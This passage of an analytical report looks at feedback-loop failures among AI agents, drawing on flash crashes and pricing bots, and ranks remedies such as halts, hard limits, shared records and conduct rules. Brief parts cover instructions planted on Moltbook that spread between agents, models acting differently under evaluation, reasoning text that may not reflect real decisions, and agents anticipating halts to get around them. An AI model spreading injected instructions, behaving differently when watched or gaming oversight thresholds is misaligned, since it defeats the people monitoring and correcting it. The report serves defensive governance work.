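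| Speed | Minutes | One turn a day for about six weeks | Mostly half an hour, on the exchange with the best records | Seconds or less for each turn |
| Harm | Over 20,000 trades at extreme prices | No new copy at a normal price | A reported $19 billion of positions closed by force | One connection slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40 |
| Who could stop it | CME for E-mini futures, no single exchange for shares | Either seller | Nobody for all exchanges | Nobody at once, but owners could install better software |
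| Could it be undone? | Partly, by cancelling the most extreme trades | Yes, by lowering the price | Mostly not, though Binance compensated some customers | Senders could resend lost data but not recover lost time |

In each incident, programs reacted to a number that other programs were changing, such as a price or a delay. That made the feedback loop possible, but it also meant people could set limits on that number as a remedy. For example, a seller can cap a price, and an exchange can stop trading when an index falls by 7%.

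### How AI agents differ

A repricing bot can only change a price, while an AI agent can also send e-mails, write code, start other agents and connect to tools its owner has never heard of. AI increasingly writes those tools. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents, in which signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An owner who lists the dangerous actions before deployment may therefore miss some that become possible later.

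Agents also affect each other through messages, which, unlike prices, can contain instructions. An agent that follows these instructions may pass them on. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to plant such instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If each affected agent passes the instructions to more than one other on average, they spread like a computer virus, even if no price moves.

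AI agents can adapt between updates by reading about past events and keeping notes, whereas trading programs mostly change when their owners update them. There may also be no single number to watch. If purchasing, delivery and customer-service agents start to overload one another, one company might notice a longer queue and another more cancelled orders, and neither would have reason to connect the two.

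The four incidents are therefore better precedents for agents that trade or set prices than for agents that mainly exchange messages.

### Warning or reassurance

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat the flash crash as a warning, as Hammond and colleagues do. They expect a large market of AI agents to emerge without anyone planning it, with few barriers between it and the ordinary economy, so a crash among the agents could harm businesses and households. They also predict "high-frequency negotiation", in which people's agents bargain ever faster to get better deals, which could make everyday purchases as fast and as hard to supervise as share trading.

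The same incidents can also seem reassuring. In the 2010 flash crash, share prices recovered within about twenty minutes. A bookseller ended a pricing loop by changing one price, and engineers ended the congestion collapse with a few lines of code. None of these recoveries required a ban on trading algorithms or repricing bots.

But the quick recovery from the 2010 flash crash depended on buyers who had their own estimates of what the shares were worth. The price of *The Making of a Fly* rose for about six weeks because neither bot checked it against an estimate of the book's value. Permanent remedies also took years. US exchanges finished introducing price bands four years after the flash crash and declared the audit trail complete after fourteen. If agents take over a new activity within months, the same failure could happen several times before anyone has a remedy ready.

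The reassuring view is most convincing where somebody controls the place where agents meet and the losses are only money.

### A discount and a thousand purchasing agents

Reid and colleagues' example of agents that all switch to the cheapest supplier shows what happens without such control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 purchasing agents each order one carton of printer paper a day from one of two suppliers, North and South. Both suppliers charge $20 a carton and normally receive 500 orders a day. Each supplier's pricing program raises the $20 price by 1% for every 100 orders above 500 the day before and lowers it by 1% for every 100 below.

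North now offers a 2.5% discount for one day. If the buyers were people who rarely compare prices, a 1% price difference might move only 20 orders to the cheaper supplier, so the discount would bring North 50 extra orders. The next day, North's price would be 0.5% above $20 and South's 0.5% below. North would get 20 fewer orders than usual that day, 8 more the day after, and 3 fewer the day after that. The advantage changes sides every day because the loop multiplier, −0.4, is negative, and the effect fades because 0.4 is less than 1.

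AI agents can compare prices before every order. If a 1% price difference moves 80 orders instead of 20, the multiplier is −1.6 and the swings grow, even though all the programs are working as intended. North receives 700 orders on the day of the discount, then 180, then 1,000, then none. From then on, all the orders go to one supplier one day and the other the next. If each can ship 700 cartons a day, 300 buyers a day go without paper, although the two suppliers could ship 1,400 between them.

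The remedies depend on where the agents interact. Governance is singular if the agents order for the branches of one retail chain that also owns both warehouses. It is federated if independent buyers and suppliers meet on an online marketplace. The environment is open if the agents order directly from the suppliers' websites.

### Halts

The marketplace could halt switching whenever more than 300 buyers change supplier in a day. In the example, at least 520 buyers switch the day after the discount. During the halt, agents could still reorder from their previous supplier.

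As with stock exchanges, how trading resumes is critical. The swings continue if both suppliers resume with the prices their programs had calculated, but if the marketplace resets both prices to $20, each supplier gets 500 orders again, at least until the next discount. The retail chain could do the same for its own warehouses.

On the open Internet, North could stop accepting orders, but all 1,000 would then go to South, which can ship only 700. Similarly, when the New York Stock Exchange alone slowed trading in 2010, orders went elsewhere.

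Reid and colleagues write that a halt across platforms would require operators to stop together, coordinate how they restore earlier versions of shared tools, and investigate the incident jointly. Computer security teams already coordinate in similar ways, but no standards body has brought agent platform operators together to arrange this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business. Stock exchanges don't face this uncertainty, because their halts follow rules that a regulator has approved.

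*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting a controlled market of agents in stages. The market operator would start by raising transaction fees or limiting how often particularly active agents can act, and in a severe case would pause all non-essential activity. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of computing power, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. These triggers would work even in systems without prices.

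Their rule for restarting is less convincing. Full operation would resume only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Investigators took nearly five months to explain the flash crash, but E-mini trading resumed after a five-second halt. Exchanges can reopen before anyone knows the cause because the halt has a fixed length and an auction sets a new price. A market of agents would need a similarly safe way to restart without a full explanation.

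Breeden suggests studying circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a financial market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, though so far no rule is planned. Such a halt shouldn't depend on finding a fault, since most of the programs in the flash crash worked as designed. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. Both agreed in April to take steps.

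### Bounds and hard limits

A price ceiling in either bot would have stopped the fly book's price from climbing further, but both paper suppliers need a limit. If each keeps its program's price within 1% of $20, the prices never differ by more than 2%. North's orders swing between 340 and 660, and both suppliers can fill all the orders they get. If only North adopts the limit, South's price still moves freely, and North gets 900 orders one day and 100 the next.

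The retail chain or the marketplace can impose the limit on both suppliers, but on the open Internet each supplier has to adopt it voluntarily. A cap on how much an agent may buy wouldn't help in any of the three settings, because each agent orders only one carton.

Hard limits are still useful against many other failures, and an owner can set them without anyone's permission. Reid and colleagues recommend limits on how fast an agent acts, how often it uses tools and how many resources it consumes in total, but they admit that the thresholds are hard to choose. As at Knight Capital, the limit has to work outside the program it restrains, because an agent that misunderstands its task may also misunderstand the limit.

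An agent that can start other agents needs a combined limit for itself and the agents it starts. If an agent with a $1,000 spending limit starts 20 helpers with the same limit, they can spend $21,000 together. Citigroup's basket of orders needed a combined limit for the same reason.

An owner could also limit an agent's lifetime. Internet packets carry a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, which prevents it from circling indefinitely. An agent could stop after a certain number of actions or days unless its owner renews it. This would eventually end an exchange of automatic e-mails between two agents, even if both owners had forgotten about the agents. An agent that provides a continuous service would need a replacement ready before it expires.

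Limits on dollars, messages and days are easy to check by counting, but they don't cover what a message says. An agent can stay within all of them and still send one e-mail that reveals a customer's medical history.

### Tests before deployment

The retail chain can test its entire system because it owns every program. It would see the growing swings after two or three simulated days. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace's shared rules should require all participants to join tests in a common environment. Participants might first have to make their agents compatible, since those built with tools from Microsoft, Amazon or Google may follow different standards.

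In an open environment, each supplier has to guess how buyers' agents will behave. A supplier that assumes a 1% price difference shifts 20 orders, as it did with human buyers, calculates a multiplier of −0.4 and concludes that its pricing program is safe.

Even a joint test can miss a problem if the tester tries only a small disturbance. Suppose the agents ignore the first percentage point of any price difference, so a 2.5% discount brings North only 120 extra orders. The daily swing then shrinks to 112, 99, 79 and 46 orders, and then to nothing. But a 3% discount brings 160 extra orders, and the swing grows to 176, 202 and 243 until one supplier gets every order.

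AI agents are easier to test than trading programs in one respect. A bank can't obtain a competitor's trading program, but anyone can rent the commercial language models that competitors' agents probably run on. The tester still has to guess what instructions and tools competitors have added.

Models also sometimes behave differently when they are tested, and Breeden mentions evidence of this. Reid and colleagues suggest checking for it by telling the agent in some runs that it is under evaluation and in others that nobody is watching, with everything else the same. They also recommend repeating tests after deployment and comparing an agent's behaviour with its own earlier behaviour. The comparison can reveal a change in the agent even when the agents around it have changed too, but it can't show whether the new combination of agents is safe.

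### Shared records and agent identifiers

North's records show that its orders disappeared, and South's show that its orders doubled. An investigator has to combine both sets of records to learn that the same buyers were moving back and forth. The marketplace already has the data to do this, but the open Internet has nothing like the compulsory reports behind the Consolidated Audit Trail.

Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation keep cryptographically signed records of its own agents' actions, in a form that reveals any later changes. The signature commits the organisation to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true. If two organisations sign contradictory records of the same transaction, an investigator knows to examine that transaction.

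Investigators also need to know whose agent was involved. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that markets admit an agent only if it has a unique cryptographic identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. Any agents it helped create would need one too. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues discuss credentials that a trusted issuer, such as a marketplace, signs to confirm an agent's past conduct. Another agent can check the signature but has to trust the issuer. Regulators could revoke these credentials or make it illegal to do business with unregistered agents.

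Identifiers are hard to introduce in open environments because nobody has the authority to issue them to everyone. Reid and colleagues, citing *IDs for AI Systems* by Chan and colleagues, compare this with website security before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. Let's Encrypt helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. No comparable service exists for AI agents, and people who run agents on their own computers may have no issuer at all. On Moltbook, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

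Payment companies may solve part of the problem. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks involved see that an agent made the purchase. This would help explain a wave of unusual purchases, but not one of unusual messages.

Records of AI agents could be better than the audit trail in one respect. The audit trail doesn't record why a program acted as it did, but a language-model agent often writes down its reasoning, and its owner can keep the text. Reid and colleagues warn, however, that a readable explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.

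### Reversal

A mistake can be reversed only if someone notices it in time and whatever was exchanged can be returned. Exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades of the flash crash because they had records of who owed what to whom. Amazon could cancel most of the penny orders in 2014 because the goods hadn't left the warehouse.

Reid and colleagues recommend a clearance period before transactions between agents become final. They describe a buyer who accidentally sets an agent's spending limit at $20,000 instead of $10,000. The buyer corrects the limit during the negotiations, but the agent checked it only at the start and agrees to a price above $10,000. A clearance period would let the buyer cancel before the seller ships anything. Without one, the buyer depends on the marketplace's dispute process.

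A free right to cancel can make demand look higher than it is. If each of the 1,000 purchasing agents orders from both North and South and later cancels one order, each supplier receives 1,000 orders and raises its price by 5%, even though the buyers planned to keep only half of the orders. The suppliers' programs should therefore count an order only after the clearance period, or the marketplace should charge for cancellations.

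The retail chain can correct an internal order at any time. The marketplace can hold payments until the clearance period ends. On the open Internet, a buyer may have to rely on the seller's goodwill or go to court. No one in any of the three settings can retrieve confidential information once an outsider has read it.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before they take on high-risk tasks. An agent would lose its deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The lost deposit could compensate the victims of a fraudulent agent, but not the buyers who went without paper, since none of the agents in that case did anything wrong. A fund that paid regardless of fault would suit interaction failures better, though its members would have to agree on how to divide the cost.

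### Rules of conduct for each agent

The Internet recovered from congestion collapse because individual senders changed how they reacted to delays. Purchasing agents could follow a similar rule. Instead of comparing prices every day, each agent would do so with a probability of one in four, and otherwise reorder from its previous supplier. The multiplier would then be

0.75 + 0.25 × (−1.6) = 0.35

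North's discount now brings 50 extra orders at first, then about 18, then 6. No agent needs to know what the others are doing, and nobody has to coordinate them.

In this model, the swings fade as long as at least about 44% of the agents follow the rule, even if the rest compare prices every day. Agents that ignore the rule would then gain little, because North's and South's prices would soon be nearly equal. If too few agents follow it, the price difference can reach 10%, and an agent that sticks with its supplier may pay the higher price.

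The retail chain could give all its agents this rule, and a marketplace could make it a condition of entry. In an open environment, the best hope is to include the rule in the software people use to build agents. TCP spread this way, as part of the operating system. Owners could still remove the rule, particularly from open-source agents.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks can make agents slower and more expensive, which would give agents without them a commercial advantage. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. Floyd had a similar worry that companies might sell a "faster TCP". In the paper-buying example, a marketplace could enforce the rule more directly by delaying frequent changes of supplier.

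The right rule is less clear for agents that negotiate or exchange messages. A limit on replies to the same address is an obvious start, and Reid and colleagues recommend that agents identify themselves to the websites they visit. But negotiating agents have no signal for when to slow down that is as simple and reliable as a lost packet.

### When stopping is dangerous

A trading halt delays trades, but halting AI agents could also interrupt a service. If purchasing agents were ordering oxygen for hospitals, a pause of several days might do more harm than the swings it was meant to stop. Stopping halfway through a task can also be worse than never starting, for example if an agent has cancelled the old delivery but hasn't booked a new one.

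Tomašev and colleagues partly address this by exempting essential activity from a full pause. Every owner would have a reason to call their own agent essential, so the operator would need to decide exemptions before an emergency. Tomašev and colleagues also want overseers to be able to safely stop and later resume a whole task by tracking the subtasks an agent has passed to others.

A halt can also block only some actions. The marketplace in the example stops buyers from switching suppliers but still accepts orders, so the hospitals would get their oxygen. A halt could also return agents to their last stable arrangement. This doesn't work when that arrangement has become dangerous, as when the usual supplier has run out. Someone else then has to be able to take over. Breeden asks whether banks should be able to provide one another's basic functions after a cyberattack, as a Ukrainian programme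 has prepared banks to do since 2022. The same question applies to companies that depend on agents.

### Harm that is too slow for a threshold

If both paper suppliers' pricing programs learn to raise the $20 base price by 0.1% a day, no buyer has a reason to switch, so no halt begins. After a year, paper costs about $28.80, or 44% more. German petrol stations' margins also rose without any sudden event after the stations adopted pricing software.

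Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace look for matching price rises and suspend the sellers involved. But competing sellers also raise prices together when their costs rise, so the same pattern would be harmless if paper mills had started charging 44% more. As with petrol, the marketplace would need data on costs or on comparable sellers to distinguish harmful rises from harmless ones.

A circuit breaker is therefore the wrong remedy for slow harm, and lowering its threshold wouldn't help. Shared records would be more useful, provided someone who doesn't benefit from high prices examines them regularly.

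### Agents that anticipate a halt

The magnet effect that probably occurred in China in January 2016 could also affect AI agents. If agents expect the marketplace to block switching after 300 changes of supplier, an agent with the more expensive supplier has a reason to switch before then. The agents might not need experience of earlier halts to anticipate the block, because they can read the marketplace's rules.

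Reid et al. and Tomašev et al. both recommend hiding details of the safeguards from the agents. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish their thresholds, partly so that firms can prepare. Secrecy would make it harder for honest owners to test their agents, and some agents might infer the threshold anyway after a few halts. A compromise would be to publish what happens during a halt but choose the threshold at random, for example between 250 and 350 changes.

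A better remedy is to remove the advantage of switching first. If the marketplace sets both prices to $20 during the halt, an agent that stays with its supplier loses nothing. Agents have much less reason to rush when their owners lose little during a halt. An exchange can't set prices this way for shares because it can't know the right price.

### Which remedies transfer most readily

The ranking below gives most weight to how much of a remedy remains when nobody governs all the agents.

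| Rank | Remedy | One organisation | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, for an owner's own agents |
| 2 | Rules of conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes, if enough agents follow them |
| 3 | Shared records | Yes | Yes, if reporting is compulsory | Between willing organisations |
| 4 | Reversal | Mostly | During a clearance period | Mainly for payments |
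| 5 | Halts | Yes | Within one platform | Not across platforms at present |
| 6 | Joint tests | Yes | Yes, but they soon become outdated | Only with stand-ins |

Hard limits come first because a company can introduce them today without knowing anything about other companies' agents. They are also the least complete remedy, because they cap each agent's contribution to a loop but don't limit the loop itself. Rules of conduct can change the loop multiplier, but researchers must first find suitable rules for activities other than buying and selling.

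Shared records rank above reversing transactions because two companies can start keeping them without waiting for a global system, and it is hard to reverse a transaction fairly without a record of what happened. Joint tests rank last because they require access to other companies' agents and must be repeated whenever those agents change. A halt also requires cooperation, but it can work even if nobody understands the agents it stops.

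Halts would move close to the top of the ranking for agents that trade on stock exchanges, because exchanges already have the authority to stop trading and brokers must already apply hard limits to agents' orders.
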